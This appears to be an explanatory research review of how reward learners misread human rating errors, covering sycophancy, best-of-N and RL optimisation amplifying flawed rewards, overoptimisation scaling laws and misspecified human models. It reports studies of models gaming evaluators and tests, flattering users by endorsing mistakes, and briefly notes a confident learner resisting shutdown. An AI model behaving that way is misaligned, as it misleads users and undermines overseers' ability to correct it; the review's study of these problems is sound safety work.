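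Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less than smaller students did. This was surprising because the larger students had more capacity to fit the errors, and their training rewarded them for doing so. This result is the best evidence here against the premise that more capable learners keep misreading human errors.

Some of the decline in agreement may occur simply because larger students know more. Models of similar size tend to find the same questions hard, so a small student would share many of its teacher's errors even if it trained on correct labels. A larger student would get more of those questions right, which is still an improvement for a user who wants correct answers.

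Burns and colleagues also warned that the comparison with human supervisors may be too optimistic. Their large models had never been trained to predict small models, whereas language models train on enormous amounts of human writing. Future models may therefore imitate human errors much more easily than the large models imitated the small models' errors.

### Errors that are easy to predict

One experiment tested this concern by changing the kind of error. The teacher was a simple classifier trained on some of the features in a language model's internal representation of science questions. The student was a classifier with access to more of the features, so it could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student did little better than the teacher and copied many of its errors.

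They then replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of one of the imitable teachers. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been without them, which means it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In another test, with language models on the ordinary tasks, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt that gave the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought. This made the teacher trivial to imitate, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They also created labels that were wrong only on the longest prompts, a pattern that a model can easily learn. Students overfitted to these errors much faster than to a small model's natural mistakes.

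In many cases, it helped to train the student on a mix of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, rounded to a definite yes or no, rather than on the teacher's label alone. The largest students' own answers eventually received 75% of the weight. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this mixed training raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the prompt contained the teacher's answer, average recovery was only about 5%, although the method still helped on several tasks.

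This method relies on the student's confident answers being better than the teacher's. That is plausible for a science question the student can answer from pretraining. But if the student has picked up the same misconception as the raters, the method would reinforce it.

Later theory describes similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limitations to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It recommends a teacher whose confidence matches its accuracy and warns against training the student for too long. It also proves, for the separate task of predicting numerical quantities, that under certain assumptions the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as they disagree.

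### Sycophancy and model size

*Rater State Bias* describes two results on sycophancy, which offers evidence about a bias that comes from people. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Perez and colleagues tested language models with questions written by other models and found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

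This fits the idea that larger models learn human biases better, but doesn't establish it. Larger models may just be better at recognising a user's opinions and continuing the text in agreement with them, which they could learn from pretraining without any biased ratings. The Perez results are also from 2022, and models several generations old are a weak guide to current ones.

Other kinds of bias don't simply grow or shrink with scale either. *Rater State Bias* also describes work by Hall and colleagues on how machine-learning models exaggerate biases in their training data. The amount of exaggeration varied with the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the length of training, and more data did not consistently increase or reduce it.

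*AGI Ruin* argues in items 12 and 13 that some problems appear only at high levels of capability, because a more intelligent system has options that weaker ones lack. If so, any of these trends could change in stronger models. The decline in copied errors that Burns and colleagues saw could reverse, and so could the rise in sycophancy.

### When pretraining helps

In a comment on his dialogue, Davis drew on a distinction from Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*. For example, one video-labeling system might predict the label a person would give, while another connects videos with descriptions in roughly the way a person's brain does. The two would agree on ordinary videos, but a video of text offering $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple might lead the first system to label it an apple. Davis argued that which kind of system training produces is an empirical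 question that reasoning about perfect learners cannot settle.

Pretraining can favour the second kind, at least for a while. Suppose a pretrained learner starts with odds of a million to one that a correct answer is worth 1 more than a flattering one, rather than 1 less. In the flattery example, each comparison between the two typically divides those odds by about 1.6, so about 30 such comparisons would cancel the head start. If one comparison in five involves flattery, this would take about 150 comparisons in all, far fewer than developers usually collect. Neural networks do not update this neatly, but the calculation suggests why a student might improve at first and then start copying its teacher's mistakes.

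Random errors don't build up evidence for a false alternative in this way, so the head start from pretraining lasts. Pretrained knowledge is therefore most useful when the teacher's mistakes are hard to predict, the model already has good information about the right answer, and training on the ratings is brief. Mistakes in human ratings are often predictable, because people's biases are common in the text that models learn from.

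A model pretrained on a lot of text might have learned that people value correct answers but are swayed by flattery. This explanation predicts the same choices as "people value flattery", and pretraining could provide good evidence for favoring it. But a standard reward model has no separate term for raters' errors, so it uses what it has learned about flattery to score flattering answers higher.

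## Why stronger optimisation makes a misread reward more harmful

A system that only imitates people needs no theory of human error. Better predictions bring it closer to human performance but never past it. Paul Christiano has pointed out that a system meant to outperform people must sometimes act differently from them, and that its theory of error determines which of their behaviour it discards as a mistake. He therefore regards that theory as the main part of the problem.

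The noise model is a theory of this kind, and it treats the less common choice in a given kind of situation as the mistake. In the flattery example, raters chose the flattering answer 73% of the time, although by their own values the correct answer was worth 1 more. A chatbot that imitated those choices would give the correct answer 27% of the time. A chatbot that maximised the reward learned from the same choices would never give it, because the noise model treats the 27% as mistakes. If the raters had erred only at random, the imitator would give the correct answer 73% of the time and the maximiser would always give it. So maximising can be better or worse than copying, depending on which answer the learned reward ranks higher.

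### Picking the best of many drafts

Most systems, including best-of-N, fall somewhere between ignoring the learned reward and maximising it completely. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 1% of the time and a correct one otherwise, and the learned reward scores the flattering answer one point higher. Best-of-N then returns a flattering answer whenever at least one of the N drafts is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. With a reward that ranked the answers correctly, it would do so only when all N drafts were flattering, which has probability 0.01^N.

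| Drafts (N) | Flattering answers, misread reward | Flattering answers, correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 15% | practically none |
| 64 | 47% | practically none |
| 256 | 92% | practically none |

The learner's mistake is the same size in every row. At N = 1 it does no harm, because the system doesn't use the reward. At N = 256 the average answer is worth 0.91 less to the user than at N = 1, but the average learned score is 0.91 higher, so a developer who watched only the learned score would see steady improvement.

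These figures assume that the drafts differ only in flattery, but real drafts also differ in quality, which the learned reward may measure well. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward's only mistake is about flattery. At N = 256, a flattering draft then wins only about 10% of the time, because some of the correct drafts are unusually good. The chosen answer is worth about 2.7 more than a random draft, compared with about 2.8 under a correct reward. The misreading does more harm than it did at N = 1, but the user is still much better off with the search than without it. Flattering answers would not make up half the output until N reached around two million.

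The harm from misreading a reward can grow even as the system becomes more useful overall. Whether the benefit outweighs that harm depends on how much of the difference between answers the learner has misread.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias and when it removes one

Shapira and colleagues derived general rules for best-of-N and for training a model against a learned reward. In training, developers usually maximise the average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

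average r − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ gives the original model's probability for each answer, π gives the trained model's, and η is the optimisation strength. A larger η makes the penalty weaker. If training finds the exact optimum, the trained model gives answer y with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra unit of learned reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^η. In the flattery example, this raises the share of flattering answers from 1% to 2.7% at η = 1, 60% at η = 5 and over 99% at η = 10. If the reward ranked the answers correctly, the share would instead fall to 0.4% at η = 1 and below 0.01% at η = 5.

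Small biases grow in the same way. In the stressed-rater example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the fitted gap between two equally good answers was 0.12. This gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.13 at η = 1 and by 3.3 at η = 10.

Their first theorem covers any behaviour g, such as endorsing a user's mistake, with g = 1 if an answer does so and 0 if it corrects the mistake:

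change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(η · r)) / Z

The covariance is computed over the original model's answers. It is positive when endorsing answers tend to receive larger weights exp(η · r) than correcting ones. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share of endorsing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting answers. Training increases endorsement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

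The effect of optimisation also depends on how often the original model endorses the mistake. If it never does, optimisation has nothing to amplify. With a reward gap of 1, answers that endorse the mistake grow from 1% to half of all output at η = 4.6, but if they start at one in a million, they reach half only at η = 13.8.

When optimisation is weak, the sign of m₁ − m₀ depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the sign. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 3. The endorsing answers have the higher average, so weak optimisation increases endorsement. Above an η of about 2.25, the few corrections that score 3 outweigh this advantage, and endorsement falls below its original rate. A few endorsing answers with extremely high scores could cause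 the opposite reversal.

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues use an answer's rank U, the share of the original model's answers that score no higher:

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

A draft wins only if none of the other N − 1 drafts scores higher, which has probability U^(N−1). Since any of the N drafts could win, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). At N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so in the earlier table a reward gap of 0.01 would be as harmful as a gap of 1.

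Whether endorsing answers score higher depends in turn on the raters' average log-odds, so training with a fixed β on biased labels can set the direction of the drift before optimisation begins. Shapira and colleagues note that this bias need not favour one side of a debate. If raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, a dataset that covers both sides equally can still train the reward model to score agreement higher.

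*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through economic analysis. It treats training on human feedback as the same exponential reweighting, which improves quality when the objective is stable and matches what users want, but can amplify the error when the learned reward diverges from true quality.

### Testing the prediction on chatbots

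Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Each model gave a higher average reward to answers that sided with the user on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the larger models were no less prone to the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" than when they suggested a wrong one.

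They then used answers from a different model to sort the prompts by the sign of the gap, and ran best-of-N on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A larger N produced more endorsing answers on prompts where endorsement had the higher average reward, and fewer where correction did. On most prompts, a larger N made the chatbot more truthful.

The argument has a serious limit, because optimisation pushes a chatbot towards whichever answer the learned reward scores highest on each question, even when that answer is true. If the highest-scoring answer endorses the mistake on 35% of prompts, a very extensive search will push the endorsement rate towards 35%. That would be a worse rate for a chatbot that started at 10% but an improvement for one that started at 50%. Shapira and colleagues also found that the 8-billion-parameter model endorsed mistakes more often after further training by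 reinforcement learning, though this comparison covered only one pair of models.

The experiment gives good evidence that the reward gap predicts which way a chatbot will drift. The cause of the gap is less clear. The researchers produced the two kinds of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the endorsing answers may also have sounded more encouraging, and the reward models may have favoured that tone.

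### Acting in new situations

A misread reward can also do more harm when a system gains new options, even if it searches no harder than before. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on the hundredth. Suppose this person is cataloguing an archive by hand to write a history from it, and the system concludes that they enjoy cataloguing. While the system can only set out the next day's folders, this misreading is harmless, because a system that understood the goal would set out the same folders.

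Then a program becomes available that can catalogue the whole archive in an afternoon. A system that had inferred the goal correctly would offer it immediately. A system that had inferred that the person enjoys the work would withhold it, and might look for more folders. If this happens on the second day, the person loses more than three months because of the mistake. The learner's beliefs are no less accurate than before, but the two explanations now lead to different actions. Its record of correct predictions on 99 days in 100 did not indicate that this would happen.

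Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour can leave this kind of ambiguity. A driver who always goes through a village to reach the beach might want to visit the village, the beach or both, and their route can't show which until somebody builds a bypass. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide range of human models, a reward learned from behaviour in one environment isn't guaranteed to work well in another if the effects of actions or the discount rate differ at all between the two. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical learner would fail. The paper notes that the result may not apply if the designer knows that the true reward belongs to a suitably restricted set.

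The more reassuring result from Villin and colleagues is that a learner can end up roughly as good as a slightly mistaken demonstrator. That guarantee is useful for a system meant to match people but not enough for one meant to outperform them, because a learner can satisfy it and still keep the demonstrator's mistake.

As a system's reach grows, each decision also matters more. A misreading that wastes someone's evening when the system picks films could cost them years of income when it manages their savings. A learner that has become confident in a wrong reward also has less reason to accept being switched off.

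### Early experiments on optimising the wrong reward

In the best-known experiments on this question, researchers started with a reward that was wrong for reasons other than human error and measured what happened as optimisation increased. Their results are relevant to how a wrong reward leads to greater harm, but not to how human error produces one.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents on the intended ones. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, but also tested longer training, finer control and better observations.

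In one traffic task, the intended goal was to keep commutes short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, but it made the stranded passengers' commutes far longer.

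Five of the nine flawed rewards eventually led to worse results on the intended goal. In four of those cases, results fell abruptly and behaviour changed qualitatively once the network passed a certain size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. The other four rewards did not show this decline. For example, in a version of the Atari game that rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points on the intended measure.

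In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human ratings are expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

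At first both scores rose. With further optimisation, the learned score continued to rise while the gold score levelled off and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the second d with its logarithm.

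Better reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. As the reward models grew, b shrank and the peak gold score rose. More comparisons also helped. This supports the possibility that better learning offsets the harm from stronger optimisation. Using a larger language model made surprisingly little difference. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. This result comes from only those two sizes.

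Gao and colleagues also showed why simple random noise cannot explain the decline. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, then half of any rise in the learned score is a rise in the true score. Noise therefore slows the improvement but does not reverse it. For the gold score to fall, the errors must depend on the kind of answer. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might score longer answers higher even when the optimised model's answers become far too long.

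The experiment had no equivalent of flattery because the gold model's judgements were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between what raters choose and what they intend as a separate problem, which their setup leaves out. If flattery-prone raters replaced the gold model, the measured score could keep rising as the chatbot became more flattering, in which case stopping at the peak would not prevent the flattery.

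*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, which used GPT-4 as the judge. Models with less capacity made cruder mistakes in one respect, because they relied more on simple features such as length.

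### How much optimisation a reward can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original model. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks a decline. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

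When errors are random, more data makes more optimisation worthwhile, but only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M by about 6.2. But more data may not help at all if the errors are systematic, as in the flattery example, where no amount of data makes it safe to search harder.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which can be no higher than what a system would achieve by acting without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For instance, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

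Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the reward to contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1 divided by the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the term describing arbitrary rewards is 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in realistic settings.

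The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but assumes that the groups' values are independent. Human values are probably more regular than either version assumes, so a learner could generalise from less data. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information can produce a reward that is helpful at some moderate optimisation strength. Both results apply to rewards learned from human choices, but neither depends on whether people err.

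### Whether more capable models exploit flawed rewards more

Results from recent tests on language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold like those Pan and colleagues found. In one environment, models visibly exploited a flawed automatic evaluator only above a certain size, and only once tests showed that they could reason about what the evaluator would accept. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on this ability than the original versions, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training partly suppressed the exploitation itself.

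*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, describes a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, the same model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ. The DeepSeek comparison is more direct evidence about optimisation than about size, since both versions started from the same model.

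*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend as models became more capable. It gave coding agents visible tests and then checked their programs with hidden ones. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, although it never disappeared. They were better at working out what the program was supposed to do.

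This is good evidence against the idea that more capable models always exploit flawed rewards more. But a correct program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so a model that programs better can score well on the flawed measure by writing correct code. A chatbot has less scope to do this when raters reward flattery. As its writing improves, it might learn to correct people so tactfully that raters prefer the correction, and the harm would then shrink. But if raters dislike the disagreement itself, no wording will help, and a reward learned from their choices will still favour the answer that repeats the person's mistake.

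## Whether better models of human error are enough

If a learner misinterprets human behavior because its human model is wrong, the natural remedy is a better model. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, learners that assumed the right kind of bias often did well even when they assumed the wrong strength. But no model of a real person will ever be exact, so the remedy works only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

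### How much a small modelling error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about whether better human models are enough, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Both theorems represent a reward as a list of numbers θ, such as how much reaching a goal is worth. The person's true numbers are θ*, and a maximum-likelihood learner infers θ̃. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

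The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every situation, and yet

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The squared error in the reward is more than half the largest error possible, even though every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

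Their example amounts to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. The person likes low settings and behaves as the noise model predicts, except that they pick settings in a narrow range next to 1 a billion times more often than it predicts. If that range is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the noise model is almost exactly right. But a learner whose only observation falls in that range will conclude that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to deviate from the model on exactly the actions the learner sees.

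The encouraging theorem concerns the average over data sets:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*, π̃)]

Here π* gives the person's choice probabilities and π̃ gives the model's, both under the true reward. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. So an action that becomes less likely as θ rises cannot become more likely again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give the intuitive example that making chocolate more rewarding will never make someone who prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla. But they also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, because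 going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The flattery example shows how accurate the human model needs to be. With unlimited data, only the learner's formula has to satisfy the assumption, and with β = 1 and reward gaps between −1 and 1, its c is about 0.2. The noise model's error was 0.46, so the theorem allows a squared reward error of up to 4.7. The actual squared error was 4, since the learner inferred −1 instead of +1. To guarantee that the correct answer ranks first, the model error would have to be below about 0.1. If gaps can be as large as 3, c falls to 0.045 and the model error must be below about 0.02.

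Hong and colleagues also worked out limits on the model error for particular biases. If the learner assumes a discount factor of γ̃ and the person's is γ*, then

model error ≤ 2 · A · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. This limit also shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a model error of 500, about a thousand times the error in the flattery example.

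Their experiments gave much better results than these limits require. In one, simulated people had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. Some underestimated how often this happened, and others were short-sighted and settled for a smaller reward nearby. In another, the learner watched simulated pilots play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and had to infer where the landing pad was. Some pilots misjudged the effect of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game. In all these cases, the reward error grew with the model error, but less than proportionally.

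Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the learner human models that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The error in the learned reward fell as the mixture came closer to the real players, and no small error in the human model produced a very inaccurate reward.

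This is good evidence that work on human models can help. But every mixture was an interpolation between the wrong model and the right one, and a designer improving a model by guesswork can't be sure that each change moves it directly toward the right one. The learner also had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so there were few ways for its inference to go wrong.

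Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards, not how well a system would perform with the learned one. They could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment, because some environments amplify small differences between two rewards. Even the encouraging theorem therefore does not bound the harm a system could do by acting on its learned reward in a new environment.

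### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They concluded that very mild misspecification of the human model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. By their stricter standard, a mistake in the model is tolerable only if the learned reward ends up close to the true one for every reward the person might have, so a single bad case is enough to rule it out.

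Skalse and Abate also measure closeness differently, by comparing how two rewards rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change the distance. They chose this measure because a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward in place of the other loses little, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies in that environment, while a large distance means that the loss could be large.

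By this standard, no human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, such as the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. Suppose a driver values the motorway 0.01 more than the coast road. At β = 1 the driver takes the motorway 50.25% of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred ranking, which Skalse and Abate count as the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues would record a squared error of 0.0004. Their measure seems more sensible here, because a nearly indifferent driver loses almost nothing by taking the wrong road.

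The more worrying cases involve large rewards that cancel out. Suppose someone can go to the beach directly or through a village, and we change their reward by adding 950 for entering the village and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If their discount factor is 0.95, the changes cancel, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. Their behaviour stays the same, so a learner that assumes 0.95 cannot tell the original reward from the changed one. But if their discount factor is really 0.96, the change makes the village route worse by 10. Skalse and Abate proved that a mistake about the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

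A mistake about the effects of actions can do the same. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might be equally likely to land right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each landing averages 1. So does a reward of −1 for landing right, −1 for down and right, and 5 for up and right. Behaviour on the slippery floor can't distinguish these rewards. On a dry floor, where a step right always lands right, the step earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

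Hong and colleagues tested a similar mistake in their grid and found little harm. However, their learner already knew every reward except the worth of the goal, so it could not add offsetting amounts elsewhere. Their encouraging theorem also assumes that one reward fits the data better than all others. Skalse and Abate point out that this is false in most real problems. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might rule out their worst cases, but the designer would then have to make sure that the restriction did not also rule out the true reward.

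So the two results are compatible, and which is the better guide depends on how much freedom the learner has. A language model that scores text has far more freedom than a learner with one unknown number. Its training may still favour sensible rewards over strange ones with huge offsetting amounts, so the worst case need not be typical. But one way a learner becomes more capable is through a richer reward model, which removes some of the restriction that made Hong and colleagues' experiments go well.

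### Giving less weight to suspect choices

A designer may not need a full model of human error if another system can spot the choices that errors have affected. Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge for this purpose. The judge reads a question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β separately for each comparison:

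β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

Here t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β drops around it. In the main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is almost 1 for a choice with D = 0.2 and about 0.05 for a choice with D = 0.5.

Lowering β can correct a ranking that most raters get wrong only if it is lowered more for the biased choices than for the correct ones. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for all four choices, the learner scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge gives D = 0.5 to the three biased choices and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the learner scores the correct answer about 2.5 higher. If the judge gives all four choices the same D, the biased answer still scores higher.

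Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. The larger has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a biased one, then created four labels, three of which marked the biased answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

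The chatbot answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly without any of this training. The ordinary method, with β fixed at 1, lowered its score to 1.8%, while letting the judge adjust β raised it to 67.6%. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help, and neither did choosing it at random.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β set by judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
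| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also raised a second chatbot's score from 45.8% to 60.0%. It did not significantly change the first chatbot's score on a general test of truthfulness. On the smaller collection, the score rose from about 10% to 49.2%, though the test had only 21 questions.

The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's score rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, close to chance, the score rose by one point at most. The judge's failures left the original problem in place but did not make it worse.

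These experiments also relied on questions with known correct answers, which Horter and colleagues used to construct the labels as well as to mark the results. They chose the values of t and k that best separated correct answers from biased ones. They also used 20 marked examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores were systematically backwards, and reversed them there. The smaller collection needed no reversal because a stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased answer 98% of the time.

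In another test, the judge's scores reflected only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, and the chatbot scored 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. When the scores reflected only whether the chosen answer was biased, it scored 54.6%. The judge therefore has to identify which answer is the mistake, not just which questions raters often get wrong, and on questions like these that is close to identifying the right answer.

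If a judge can do that 98% of the time, a developer might ask the judge and ignore the raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, so their results don't show how much the human choices added to the judge's opinion. The method would be most valuable where people know something the judge doesn't, such as which of two holidays they would enjoy more, and the judge can still tell when a bias has distorted their choice. Multiple-choice questions with one correct answer don't test the method in that situation.

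### What raters believe they are rating

People with sound values sometimes give wrong ratings because they hold mistaken beliefs. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and people gave it a good rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner treat the rating as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. A learner that knew about the illusion would then conclude that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball rather than hover in front of it.

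They assume that an outcome's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person rates the outcome by applying the same weights to the features they believe are present. A learner given those beliefs can work out the weights from the ratings, then apply them to the true features.

One of their examples involves rating computer code. Suppose a rater gives valid code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security vulnerability. A valid program with a hidden vulnerability still gets 2 because the rater misses the flaw. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any program, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind one. A reward that favours vulnerabilities then fits the ratings as well as the true reward does.

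If the rater notices the vulnerability in another program and rates that program −3, a learner with correct information about what the rater noticed can infer the vulnerability's weight of −5 and correct the earlier program's value from 2 to −3. A learner built on the assumption that the rater sees everything would have to treat the difference in ratings as noise, because the two programs have the same features but very different ratings.

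Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of every outcome if the features people believe they see, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. Raters can miss some flaws as long as they spot each kind at least some of the time, because the learner can apply what it learns from easy cases to hard ones. This fails for flaws that no rater ever recognises, which may become more common as AI systems produce work that people can't fully check.

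Designers would also need to know what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations for the true features and a modified version of the same model for the human's beliefs. The modified version could be the model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this part of the proposal speculative and have not tested it. A model told to think like a person may change its answers without changing its internal representation of the facts.

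Modelling raters' beliefs would help if they chose the flattering answer because they thought it was right. If they knew it was wrong and chose it because it was pleasant to read, there would be no false belief to account for.

### People who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before settling on thrillers. A reward learner that treats all these choices as equally good evidence will overrate the genres the person abandoned. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a system can infer from such a person's choices.

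The paper considers two kinds of people. The first kind's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. A system that simply assumes this person most wants whatever they chose last does well at finding their favourite. If the person's total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T).

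But the system may learn nothing about the person's other preferences. Suppose they choose thrillers every time. They might love thrillers and hate everything else, or they might like all genres equally, and the system couldn't tell which, however many evenings it observed. If the service lost the rights to its thrillers, the system would have no basis for choosing what to recommend instead.

The second kind of person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, using estimates of the options' values that gradually approach the truth. Because this person continues to choose less attractive options sometimes, the frequencies reveal how much they like each one. The system can work backwards from the frequencies to the values:

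R(a) = (1/β) · (ln p(a) − average of ln p)

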